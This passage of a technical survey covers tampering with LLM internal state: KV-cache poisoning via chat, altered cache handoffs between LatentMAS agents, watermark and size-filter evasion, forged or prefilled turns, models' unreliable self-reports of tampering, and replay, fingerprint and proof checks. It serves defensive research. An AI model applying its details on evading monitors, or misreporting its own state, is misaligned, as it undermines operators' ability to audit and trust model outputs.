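Zhu and colleagues' adversary has access only to the chat interface. The attack leaves the server storing a response whose cache is conditioned on misleading reasoning that the server no longer has. The researchers tested Gemma-2-9B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the programming benchmarks MBPP and BigCodeBench. An attack on a programming task succeeded if the code ran but had a particular flaw, such as assuming that a file exists without checking.

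The attack succeeded in 40 to 79% of cases when the same question came up again, depending on the model and benchmark. When the server retrieved the caches for other, related questions, the attack succeeded in 16 to 46% of cases. The researchers filled the store with poisoned entries for this second test, so a store with mostly unpoisoned entries would probably give lower rates.

A widely used detector of injected instructions flagged only 1% of the retained responses, but this understates how visible the attack was, because the detector isn't designed to look for mistakes. The responses contained the wrong answer or the faulty code, which a careful reader could have noticed. Some of the attack's success must also have come from the visible text.

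Comparing the two kinds of cache gives better evidence of a hidden effect. When the retained text was the same, the conditioned cache led to more successful attacks than the plain cache in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, with the widest gap in programming. However, all three models are small, and the researchers tried only one detector.

### Why checksums and signatures pass

In both studies the stored state is authentic. The model computed it from real tokens, nobody altered it afterwards, and the server retrieved the intended passage. A checksum on the block therefore matches, and a MAC or signature that covers the block and its own tokens is valid.

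The text of the passage doesn't determine the state, however. If the model first read passage $R$ after some text $X$, and the current prompt has $R$ after a different text $A$, then the model gets the first of these and the second equality requires the second:

$$\big[F(X \,\|\, R)\big]_R \neq \big[F(A \,\|\, R)\big]_R$$

A tag that also covers the preceding tokens, like VeilKV's, would reject this reuse. But it would also reject harmless position-independent reuse, so an operator who adopts such a tag can, in effect, once again reuse only exact prefixes.

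Recomputing the cache from the logged prompt has a similar drawback. The result would differ greatly from the stored state, but the same would be true for any honestly reused document. To distinguish the two cases, an investigator needs $X$. They can then compute $[F(X \,\|\, R)]_R$, confirm that it matches the stored state, and read $X$ to see what the passage was conditioned on.

### Agents that send caches instead of text

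When one agent passes its cache to another, the receiver can continue without reading the sender's material again. Systems differ in what they send, and *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) lists embeddings, hidden states and KV caches. In LatentMAS, a research system that several of the studies below build on, each agent hands over the keys and values for every position at every layer. Some positions have no text because the agents also take latent steps, in which the model feeds an internal vector back into itself instead of choosing a word.

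If the agents run on different models, a trained converter has to translate the cache. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that this translation can weaken the receiving model's safeguards, because that model never encodes the original text.

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) studies a team of specialists who each hold part of the evidence. Each specialist sends a short written statement that a verifier can read, and a full KV cache that goes to a coordinator, which writes the final answer. A log of every word the agents exchanged can therefore still omit most of the information the coordinator used.

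Developers have an incentive to build systems this way. On 7,405 HotpotQA questions, a team running on Qwen3-4B got 45% exactly right with caches and 24% with written statements alone. On a 65-question benchmark, the figures were 34% and 23%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers then altered one specialist's hidden state while its statement stayed plausible. Replacing the state of its latent steps with random numbers turned all 21 correct answers on the smaller benchmark into wrong ones. Filtering by the written statements brought accuracy back to only 15%, compared with 32% in the undisturbed runs. The verifier also did badly when a compromised specialist argued for a false answer in writing. It rejected 33 of 65 compromised specialists and 89 of 188 honest ones, which is close to chance.

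A filter for unusually large vectors caught every case of random replacement, but none of the 65 cases in which the researchers optimised the altered state to stay within the normal range. They concluded that the cache needs its own protection in transit. Their message authentication code (MAC) covers the specialist's identity, the session, the model, the written statement and a hash of the cache. It accepted all 774 honest payloads and rejected all 295 tampered ones.

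The researchers got those counts by replaying old runs for which they had kept only descriptions of the caches, not the full contents. The evidence that the MAC detects changes to the cached numbers themselves comes from a smaller set of direct tests. More importantly, the MAC protects a cache only after an honest sender has produced it. A compromised specialist can compute a valid tag for any state.

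When a check on a specialist fails, the coordinator can ignore that specialist or fall back on its written statement. On the smaller benchmark, ignoring the specialist gave 34% accuracy and using its statement gave 18%. On 100 HotpotQA questions the two options were almost equal, at 45% and 46%, so an operator would have to test which works better for a given task.

### What altered handoffs do

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, measured what someone with internal access could do to a LatentMAS team of four agents without changing any visible text. In tests mostly on Qwen3-4B, they altered either an agent's own hidden states or the caches passed between agents. Altering the caches generally did more damage. With one of their three methods, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 87% to 43–50% when they altered a cache, and was 69–87% when they altered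 an agent's hidden states.

Random changes of the same size in the same places did much less harm, so the damage came from the particular direction of the change. The resulting mistakes can look like ordinary reasoning. One problem allowed fractions of a serving, and the unaltered team answered 48 grams. After the alteration, the team assumed that servings had to be whole and answered zero, and nothing in the log would show where that assumption came from.

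These accuracy figures are for the most damaging settings that still produced valid answers. When this method altered both keys and values, accuracy averaged 74% across all the valid settings tested. The study measured only wrong answers, so it provides no evidence about whether an altered handoff could make an agent leak data or misuse a tool.

A detector that used no information about the attack and measured only the size of the vectors in each layer caught 85% of the weakest changes of this kind to handoffs, with false alarms in about 4% of clean runs. It hardly ever caught weak changes to an agent's own hidden states. An adversary who knows about such a detector could probably evade it, given how the size filter failed in Brito and Baquero's tests.

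### A watermark in the cache

*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) puts evidence of a cache's origin inside the cache. The sending agent uses a secret key to add a pattern of small changes to some of the cached keys and values. The operator, who has the same secret key, measures how strongly the pattern is present and accepts the cache if the score is above 0.01. In 1,500 handoffs between LatentMAS agents, every cache passed with the right secret key and none passed with a wrong one. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was 92.4% with the watermark and 92.0% without it.

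Beheshti and Xu also report 100% detection under attack, but what they detected was the watermark in the altered caches, and their rule is to accept a cache when the watermark is found. In one test, the alteration cut the team's accuracy from 92% to 1.4%. The watermark score went from 0.307 to 0.302, which is within its normal variation, so the operator would have accepted the altered cache.

Scores for individual layers are more informative. They fell in all 17 layers that the researchers altered and in none of the other 19. But the researchers compared each altered cache with a clean copy of the same cache. An operator wouldn't have that copy and would have to compare the scores with typical scores from other conversations, which would make small drops harder to see.

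The watermark works better against an agent that discards its input and substitutes its own content. The first agent's pattern was still present at the end of all 500 normal runs, but in only 3 of 500 runs in which the second agent ignored its input. A compromised agent that keeps its input and adds misleading state would pass the check. Cache eviction causes false alarms because the pattern depends on each token's position. The method also requires all the agents to have the same architecture.

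The watermark also complicates an investigation because it deliberately changes the cache. A cache recomputed from the same input won't match the original until the investigator adds the same pattern, which requires the secret key.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute all state from the text | A full prefill for every request | Faults that occur after the prefill |
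| Recompute part of each reused passage | Computation grows with the share recomputed | Some hidden influence |
| Reuse exact prefixes only | A new prefill whenever the earlier text differs | Wrong matches and damaged blocks |
| Log the context in which each cache was made | Little storage, but access to other users' text | Prevents nothing by itself |
| Require agents to communicate in text | Lower accuracy in the available tests | False statements in the text |

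Partial recomputation is a poor way to get a trustworthy record, because the server can give up most of the saving from reuse and still hold a state that the log doesn't determine. With one method that Zhang and colleagues tested, recomputing 20% of the reused tokens left the attack succeeding 73% of the time. Recomputing 80% took 3.5 times as much computation, and the attack still succeeded 11.5% of the time.

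The extra computation required to return to exact-prefix caching depends on how an application builds its prompts. Suppose each request has a 500-token system prompt and five 2,000-token documents, in a different order every time. Prefix caching covers only the system prompt, so the server must prefill all 10,000 document tokens. Position-independent reuse that recomputes a tenth of them processes only 1,000. An application that always puts its most common documents first, in a fixed order, can avoid some of the extra computation without losing any evidence.

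The token numbers of a 10,000-token context take only 40 kilobytes to store. If that context included reused passages, the log also needs the contexts in which those were made, and so on back to text that the model read afresh. Latent steps have no token numbers, so the operator has to save the vectors that the model fed back into itself. For the five steps that each specialist took in Brito and Baquero's system, the vectors take about 26 kilobytes. An investigator could use them to rebuild the state but couldn't read them.

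The logged context is also useful before an incident. Zhu and colleagues suggest inspecting the prompt and intermediate reasoning as well as the response before the server stores a cache. This adds a moderation step for every stored entry and requires the server to keep the discarded reasoning long enough for it to be checked.

Written messages between agents give the reader of a log the most information for the least effort. In Brito and Baquero's tests on the smaller benchmark, written messages took an estimated 3.0 seconds per question instead of 2.4, but the agents didn't have to transfer about 279 megabytes of cache. The larger drawback was lower accuracy, although the messages were short and longer ones might narrow the gap. The agents must communicate only through text, because if they also send a cache, the text doesn't show what the receiver used.

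## Whether the model can tell that its record was changed

The checks described so far require access to the server, its records or its stored state. An investigator can also ask the model whether anything in the conversation looks wrong. The model answers from its internal record, which the log doesn't contain, so its answer could reveal a change that left the text intact. But the model never receives the log, so it can't compare the two. At most, it can detect that one part of its record doesn't fit the rest.

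### Words the model didn't write

Some services let a user write the start of a model's answer and have the model continue it. Developers call this prefilling a response, which is unrelated to the prefill pass in which a model reads its prompt. Safety testers use it to study situations that a model would rarely reach by itself, such as being halfway through a harmful task. As with a forged turn, the text logged as the model's then includes words it didn't generate.

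The model may have some evidence that its record was changed. While it reads a question, its activations (the vectors that pass from layer to layer) already contain information about the likely answer, and some of that information stays in the KV cache. If a planted answer is very different from the expected one, later tokens can attend to both the planted answer and the cached information about the expected one.

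Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models use this evidence. Lindsey gave each model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. Lindsey then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically said it was an accident.

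By itself, that reply doesn't show that a model consulted its earlier state, since anyone reading the transcript could see that "bread" was an odd answer. Lindsey therefore changed the state and left the text alone. For each word $w$, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about $w$, and subtracted the average for other words. The difference, $v_w$, roughly represents the concept. Lindsey then added it to the activations $h$ at one layer, on the tokens of the sentence, with a strength $\alpha$:

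$$h' = h + \alpha v_w$$

The experiment used 50 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a planted word. When Lindsey added the planted word's concept before the word appeared, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often and sometimes made up a reason why it had come to mind. Adding an unrelated word's concept didn't have the same effect, and neither did adding the matching concept later, at the follow-up question. So the model's answer depended partly on its state before the planted word.

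Lindsey tested nine released models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed a smaller one. The comparison used the best layer and strength for each model, and picking the best of so many combinations would produce some apparent effect by chance alone, so the small effects in the weaker models are poor evidence. Lindsey says failure is the norm for abilities of this kind, and notes that the tests used few prompts and put the models in a situation that never occurs in training or normal use.

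### Changing the state also changes the answer

Lindsey's result is a reason to ask the model whether its record was changed, because the model's answer reflected something that was not in the text. But whoever altered the model's internal state also altered that answer, so there is reason to distrust it.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) demonstrated this by overwriting the KV cache of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They wrote eight pairs of prompts of equal length, each with one open prompt ("Think of a food") and one specific prompt ("Describe haggis"). The model answered a prompt and then reported whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer.

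In one test, after the model freely chose a food, the researchers replaced the cached state of the open prompt with that of the haggis prompt. The model then reported that its own answer had been planted. The researchers could produce this false report in all eight subject areas, though in some areas success depended on when they began the replacement.

Replacing the cached state could also have the reverse effect and stop the model from detecting a planted opening. When the researchers planted an opening about haggis after the open prompt, the model detected it. They then tested five areas in which short planted openings reliably triggered detection, with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When they replaced the cached state with that of the haggis prompt, without changing the text, the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. An intruder who overwrites part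 of a cached history could likewise remove the mismatch that the model would otherwise have reported.

A model can also react to foreign text without reporting it. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared five models and found that each was more certain about the next word when continuing its own writing than another model's. But the part of the cache change that reversed the verdict lay entirely outside the directions they had linked to this certainty. A model may therefore have processed a passage as unfamiliar even if it reports that the passage is its own.

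### Recognising a forged turn

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct measurements of whether models notice edited history. The researchers used harmless either-or questions, such as whether a model prefers independent or blockbuster games, and kept only those the model answered the same way in seven rewordings. They then planted text that argued for the other option and asked the model whether any of its earlier content had come from someone else.

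Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9 and 35% of these changes and never disowned text it had written itself. It did best when the researchers altered its reasoning and worst when they forged a complete earlier answer, which is also the easiest change for an API customer to make. With the most helpful prompting, it recognised 95% of the changes to its reasoning. Warning models in advance also helped, but it increased false alarms.

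Models often went back to their usual preference without identifying the planted text. Opus 4.5 noticed a change without resisting it, or resisted it without noticing, in 32 to 40% of trials. After a forged earlier answer, it resisted without noticing in 28% of trials and noticed but went along with the forgery in 4%. Whether the planted text contradicted the model's preference affected resistance much more than noticing. An edit that matches what the model would have said anyway is therefore unlikely to provoke a visible reaction.

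In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced single turns in 2,772 existing conversations and asked 14 models how likely it was that a given turn had been replaced. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, rating a replaced turn as more likely to have been replaced than an original one about 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the researchers just asked the models to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever commented on a replaced turn, and they rarely did. So an operator can't assume that a model would object if someone edited its history.

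### What the models react to

Other results suggest that models often judge whether the text looks like something they would write, rather than whether they wrote it. On records of software tasks, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to label an attempt as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.6, the best model in the test with replaced turns, labeled almost every attempt as not its own, including most of its own successes.

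Formatting also misled the models. The evaluation software, Inspect, had inserted hidden tags into GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that the messages weren't its own. When Wang and colleagues removed the tags, the answers changed. Ordinary client software often reformats old messages, so a model could report tampering when only the format has changed.

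Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested Lindsey's question on ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They planted the opening of a harmful answer, let the model continue, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. When the planted opening had changed whether the model refused, the models described an average of 25.3% of the answers as intended. Qwen3-14B was best at distinguishing manipulated answers from its own, but it described 12.7% of the manipulated answers as intended and about 13% of the answers it had produced without interference as unintended.

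The answers depended as much on the wording of the question as on the model. When the researchers asked, "Did anyone tamper with your response?", the Qwen models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters almost always answered no, whether or not anyone had. An investigator who used only this question would have missed almost all of the tampering in those conversations.

Much of the models' apparent recognition came from the mechanism that makes them refuse harmful requests. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the internal direction most closely tied to refusal from six models, the difference between manipulated and ordinary answers fell to nearly zero. Removing random directions also reduced the difference in some models, so refusal isn't the whole explanation. When the planted opening was harmless, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B showed almost no recognition, but two Gemma models still showed it.

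Incident investigations usually begin because a model did something harmful, so investigators need to know whether a model also disowns harmful conduct that it really produced. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of planted histories that showed it misbehaving. They had no comparable set of real misbehaviour by the model, so nobody knows how often it would disown that too. If a model tends to disown bad conduct in general, its denial is weak evidence that the log is forged.

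Training can improve the answers. Nguyen and colleagues trained models to claim their own answers and disown manipulated ones. All models with 8 billion parameters or more improved on the question about intention, but the improvement didn't carry over to the question about tampering. Most of the trained models also became easier to manipulate with a planted opening. For Gemma-3-27B, the attack's success rate rose by up to 28.6 percentage points.

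### Noticing a change to the state

In a test closer to a state mismatch, researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Lindsey introduced this test, and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated it on two large open models with 821 concepts. In both studies, the added concept was still active while the model answered.

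Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used the setup closest to an altered cache. They added the concept only while the model computed the cache for the first turn, whose text they had fixed in advance, and stopped adding it before asking the question. Any sign of the change therefore had to come from the stored keys and values.

| Study and model | Changes detected | False alarms |
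|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 20%, with the concept correctly named | 0 in 100 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B | Up to 53.9%, depending on the layer | 0 in 30 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 31.7%, depending on the layer | 0 in 50 trials |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The same model, after reading a document on how a model could detect such changes | 39.9% | 0.8% |

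The document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, whose accuracy fell from 75% to 38%. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the evidence of a change was strong in the later middle layers but faded in the last few, before it could affect the answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found that models detect more than they report by default, but its results varied less with the prompt. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, removing refusal directions in Gemma3-27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

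Even a correct report of a change gives an investigator little information about it. In Lederman and Mahowald's tests, Qwen3-235B often detected a change but named the wrong concept, and 74.8% of its wrong guesses were "apple". At one setting, the same model also reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did about as well when they told it, falsely, that they had changed its weights. They also cite work by Singh and colleagues, in which models couldn't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matching change to the input. An investigator therefore can't use a model's report to decide whether to look for an assembly mismatch or a state mismatch.

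All these studies added strong, meaningful concepts. Random changes were harder to detect. Lindsey had to make random vectors much larger before Opus 4.1 detected any, and it then detected 9 in 100. In the test with the altered cache, random noise hardly changed the answers. A flipped bit is more like noise than a concept, so a model would probably miss most memory faults. None of the studies tested whether a model can detect that a rule's entries are missing from its cache.

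### What a report is worth

Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of conversations have an altered record, and the model reports a change in a fraction $r$ of those and a fraction $f$ of the others. The probability that a report is correct is

$$P(\text{altered} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

After reading the document, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B correctly reported altered records at a rate of $r = 0.399$ and raised false alarms at a rate of $f = 0.008$. If one conversation in 10,000 had an altered record, then in a million conversations the model would correctly report about 40 of the 100 altered ones and raise about 8,000 false alarms. Only about one report in 200 would be right. The studies that found no false alarms don't remove this concern, because zero in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

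A report is more likely to be correct when there is already a reason for suspicion. At the same rates, if one in ten of the conversations under investigation had an altered record, about 85% of reports would be correct. That is enough to justify comparing the turns with saved responses, checking the cached blocks and looking for unexplained edits. But real alterations may be much harder to detect than the ones in the experiment, so an operator should first measure both rates on conversations with known changes, using the same wording.

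The operator also has to ask the model while the original cache is still in memory, preferably in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question doesn't affect the model's later work. If an investigator resends the log a week later, the server computes a new cache from the text, without any damage the old one had. The model can then only judge whether the text looks like its own, which the investigator can check far more reliably by comparing the text with saved hashes of the model's responses.

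If the model reports nothing unusual, the investigator learns very little. In the example with one altered record in 10,000, that report lowers the probability of an alteration only to about one in 16,500. Someone who has changed the cache may also have changed the answer, and Lindsey warns that more capable models could learn to misreport their internal states. Nguyen and colleagues recommend screening a model's outputs with an independent safeguard instead of relying on the model's own account. Checking a log also requires independent evidence, because a model that answers from an altered record can't verify that record.

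## Replaying the log to test whether it explains the output

Replaying the log through a trusted copy of the model can provide independent evidence of whether the log explains the output. This is the most general check on a log because it doesn't assume a particular cause for a mismatch. A lost summary, a colliding cache key and an overwritten block can each lead to an answer that the logged input doesn't explain.

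The investigator joins the logged prompt and answer into one sequence, which the copy reads in a single prefill instead of generating the answer again. This produces the model's score for every possible next token at every position, and the investigator compares those scores with the token in the log. The copy scores each position from the logged tokens before it, so an early difference doesn't affect later comparisons. Prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decoding, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues note in *DiFR* (2025). One pass over the conversation covers every answer if the history stayed unchanged between turns, but if compaction or cleared reasoning changed the prompt, each version needs its own pass.

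A replay needs:

- The exact weights, in the number format the server used.
- The token numbers of the answer and of the assembled prompt, including hidden prompts and inserted notices.
- The sampling settings. A server usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The temperature sets how much the choice varies, and other settings exclude unlikely tokens.
- The seed, which is the number from which the server generates its random choices, and the sampling algorithm that uses it.
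- The compression settings, if the server evicted or quantised part of the cache.

The sampling settings and the seed are additions to the fields that an operator needs to record for each call anyway.

### Why an honest replay can differ

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains rounding with decimal numbers limited to three significant digits. Adding 23.4 to 1230 gives 1253.4, which the computer rounds to 1250. Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

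On a busy server, the order in which numbers are added depends mostly on the batch size. The graphics processor divides a sum among its cores differently when it handles eight requests together than when it handles one. Customers can't see how many other people are using the server, so the variation looks random to them. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and gave 80 different answers. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and type of graphics processors matter too. The problem is worse for reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

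An operator can remove the effect of batch size by using kernels (the small programs that run on a graphics processor) that always add in the same order. vLLM and SGLang both offer this, according to *LLM-42* (2026). An early version reduced tokens served per second by about 20%, though DeepSeek reports little overhead for the kernels in its V4 models. *LLM-42* proposes a method that takes less compute when only some requests need reproducible answers, such as those an auditor will check. The server generates tokens at full speed, verifies them with a fixed order of addition, and returns to the last matching token if any differ.

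### Reproducing every bit

An operator who records enough detail can reproduce an ordinary server's output without special kernels. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran unmodified serving software repeatedly with the same type of graphics processor, weights, software versions, batch size and split of the model across processors. The results were identical to the last bit, even on different physical cards of the same type. The number of other requests in the batch could affect an answer, but their content never did.

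Cankaya found one exception, in kernels where each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition varies from run to run. Some kernels that unpack integer weights work this way. Among the larger models Cankaya tested, only Kimi-K2-Thinking gave varying results for this reason.

An auditor doesn't need the same hardware either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how NVIDIA's chips round. It matched all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared in an attention block of Qwen3-4B. The server only has to save a hash of one vector from the last layer, because that vector depends on the computation before it. An altered cache would pass only if it left the vector unchanged to the last bit.

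For an exact replay, the investigator has to repeat the decoding steps instead of using a faster single pass, because prefill and decoding round differently. The operator also has to record the batch size at every step. If part of the prompt came from a prefix cache, the investigator needs the batch records of the request that first computed that part as well.

### Scoring the tokens that differ

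Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, tolerates rounding differences and flags larger ones. It relies on a common sampling algorithm, in which the server adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's score for token $i$, $T$ the temperature and $g_i$ the random number. An investigator with the seed can generate the same $g_i$, so for an honest log only rounding in $\ell_i$ can change the choice. For a logged token $y$, the measure of divergence is

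$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_y + T g_y)$$

The gap between the replay's highest total and the logged token's total is zero when the replay picks the logged token. Suppose the highest total is 5.3. If the logged token's total is 5.2, the gap is 0.1, and rounding could easily have reversed the order. If the logged token's total is 1.3, the gap is 4.0, which rounding is very unlikely to explain.

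In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The investigator limits extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares that average with those from honest runs, which establish what counts as "within rounding error" for the setup.

The researchers tested three open models with up to 30 billion parameters, using about a million output tokens for each configuration. They judged each detector by how well it worked while wrongly flagging at most 1% of honest batches. For the two models with 8 billion parameters, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed or weights stored at 4 bits. Detecting a KV cache stored at 8 bits took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 took at most a few thousand.

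The 8-bit cache test is the closest of these to a state mismatch, and 1,000 to 5,000 tokens is more than most single answers contain. Small changes often leave over 95% of the tokens the same, so any one answer provides little evidence. The method is therefore much better at finding a persistent fault than at showing that a particular answer came from a slightly altered state.

The replay's hardware also affects detection. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the averaged gap reliably detected the change in temperature when the replay used the same type of graphics processor as the server, but not when the researchers pooled honest runs from two types.

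Without the seed, an investigator can still check how probable the logged tokens were. Detecting some changes this way, including quantisation, takes five to ten times as many tokens as it would with the seed. The check is also easy to fool, since a provider can hide lower-precision weights by adjusting the temperature until the average probability looks right. At temperature zero, no seed is involved because the server always picks the highest-scoring token. A customer of a company that hosts an open-weight model can use temperature-zero requests for spot checks today, although a dishonest host could run only those requests properly.

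### Fingerprints of the internal state

A changed state often produces the same token, so comparing internal numbers gives more evidence per token than comparing the tokens alone. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes the model's final-layer vector once every 32 tokens and encodes its 128 largest values, which rounding affects least, in a 258-byte fingerprint. For 100,000 generated tokens, the fingerprints take about 0.8 MB, compared with 14.7 GB for the KV cache of Qwen3-8B.

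During a replay, the investigator recomputes the vector and counts how many of the 128 values have a different exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its rough size. The check fails if more than 38 exponents differ, and two other thresholds limit smaller differences. Honest replays never had more than 28 mismatches, even with different graphics processors and attention programs.

To test for hidden prompts, the researchers added instructions that the replay didn't have. One told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement, and the shortest told it in a few words to praise tacos. Every altered case had at least 67 mismatches. The fingerprints also revealed every substitution between four models and every use of 16-bit arithmetic in place of the expected 32-bit.

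Ong and colleagues report no false positives and no missed changes, but they chose the thresholds after looking at the same error statistics. The result is therefore good evidence that the altered cases differed greatly from the unaltered ones, and weaker evidence of the error rate on new data. They expect small changes to a prompt to be much harder to detect. The margin for 8-bit arithmetic was narrow, and they didn't test cache compression.

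Karvonen and colleagues tested a related fingerprint that compresses the whole vector with a random projection. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and an 8-bit KV cache from about four tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, or 16 to 20 on the 30-billion-parameter model. This is the more promising method for an operator who wants to find state mismatches in individual answers.

But a fingerprint doesn't show that the model chose the text. Someone could write any answer, run it through the real model and save the resulting fingerprints, which would pass. To rule this out, the investigator also has to check the tokens against the seed. Neither check fully covers speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test speculative decoding, and TOPLOC can't detect a provider who uses the small model to write the answer and runs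 the large one only to produce fingerprints.

### Serving faults that evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that affected the company's servers in August and September 2025. From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a longer context window. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

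Another fault, introduced on August 25, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an answer to an English question might contain Thai characters. A third came from a compiler error that could exclude the most likely token. That error depended on the batch size and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

Anthropic's evaluations didn't catch the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed. Even if the logs of those conversations were complete and accurate, a reader would have been wrong to take an odd answer as evidence of what the model tends to do.

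Token-by-token replay would probably have exposed the last two faults, because both produced tokens that a working copy would rarely choose. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a similar fault by making the sampler ignore the model's scores for 1% of tokens. Their method detected the fault on Llama-3.1-8B, but the simple average missed the mildest version on the 30-billion-parameter model. An operator could also run the check automatically, without an engineer reading private messages.

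However, the replay would have needed different software. An exact replay on the faulty servers could have repeated the error and confirmed the wrong answer. Anthropic found that the faulty code gave correct results on ordinary processors. An exact replay is good evidence that a particular setup produced an output, but showing that the setup worked correctly requires an independent implementation.

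### Proofs for customers without the weights

Customers of a closed model can't replay its answers because they don't have the weights or the hidden prompts. The provider could run the replay for them, but they would have to trust its report. If the provider does the extra work of producing a cryptographic proof, customers can check the report without having to trust the provider, repeat the computation or see the weights.

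Proving every step is far too slow for routine use. Ong and colleagues estimate that an earlier system, zkLLM, would need more than three weeks to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. Newer systems therefore prove only some answers, or only part of each answer.

In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the provider publishes a commitment to its model, a hash that fixes the weights without revealing them. It also commits to the scores it computed for every answer. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, identifies itself only after receiving the answers, and demands proofs. Each proof reruns the answer on a high-precision version of the model and shows how far the committed scores were from the correct ones.

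The researchers measured the distance between the two sets of probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. With Llama-3-70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps in honest 16-bit runs, at 1.7% in 8-bit runs, and at 11% when they substituted the 8-billion-parameter model. A single audit caught 1.3 to 10.3% of 8-bit answers across four models, and 42 to 99% of substituted answers for the two models with a smaller substitute. Thousands of honest requests produced no false alarms, so the researchers extrapolated from a fitted curve to estimate a false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000.

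Such an audit can expose a provider that routinely saves money, but it is little help in investigating one past conversation. The auditor checks its own requests, and the provider may delete the committed scores if nobody asks for a proof within a set time.

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides the computation of one answer into chunks. The provider commits to all the numbers passed between chunks before anyone selects which chunks to prove. Llama-2-70B required 163 chunks, and Lim and Yong proved the first, the last and three chosen at random from the rest. If one of the 161 chunks between the first and last was wrong, the chance of selecting it was 3 in 161, or 1.9%. It would take 160 independent audits of the same fault to have a 95% chance of selecting the faulty chunk at least once.

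The random choice of chunks has to come from outside the provider. Otherwise a dishonest provider could fabricate part of the computation, see which chunks were selected, and try again until the selection missed the fabricated part. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

The proof covers an integer version of the model, which is a larger problem for anyone checking a log. In a test at 334,705 positions, this version agreed with the floating-point original on the most likely next token about 85% of the time. A valid proof is therefore evidence of what the integer version would output, which may not be what the production server computed.

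### Proving the hidden prompt

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks the server's own arithmetic against published rounding limits instead of using the integer version. The provider commits in advance to the weights, the number formats, the sampling rule, and the hidden prompts and templates. After answering, it proves that a computation with this configuration, including any injected content and hidden reasoning, produced the visible text. In a multi-turn conversation, each proof also refers to the hidden history of the previous proof.

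Of the three proof systems, this one comes closest to testing both equalities for a closed model. The proof should fail if the provider used a system prompt other than the one it committed to, or returned a stored answer to an earlier request. A valid proof shows that the provider used the committed prompt, but it doesn't let the customer read that prompt.

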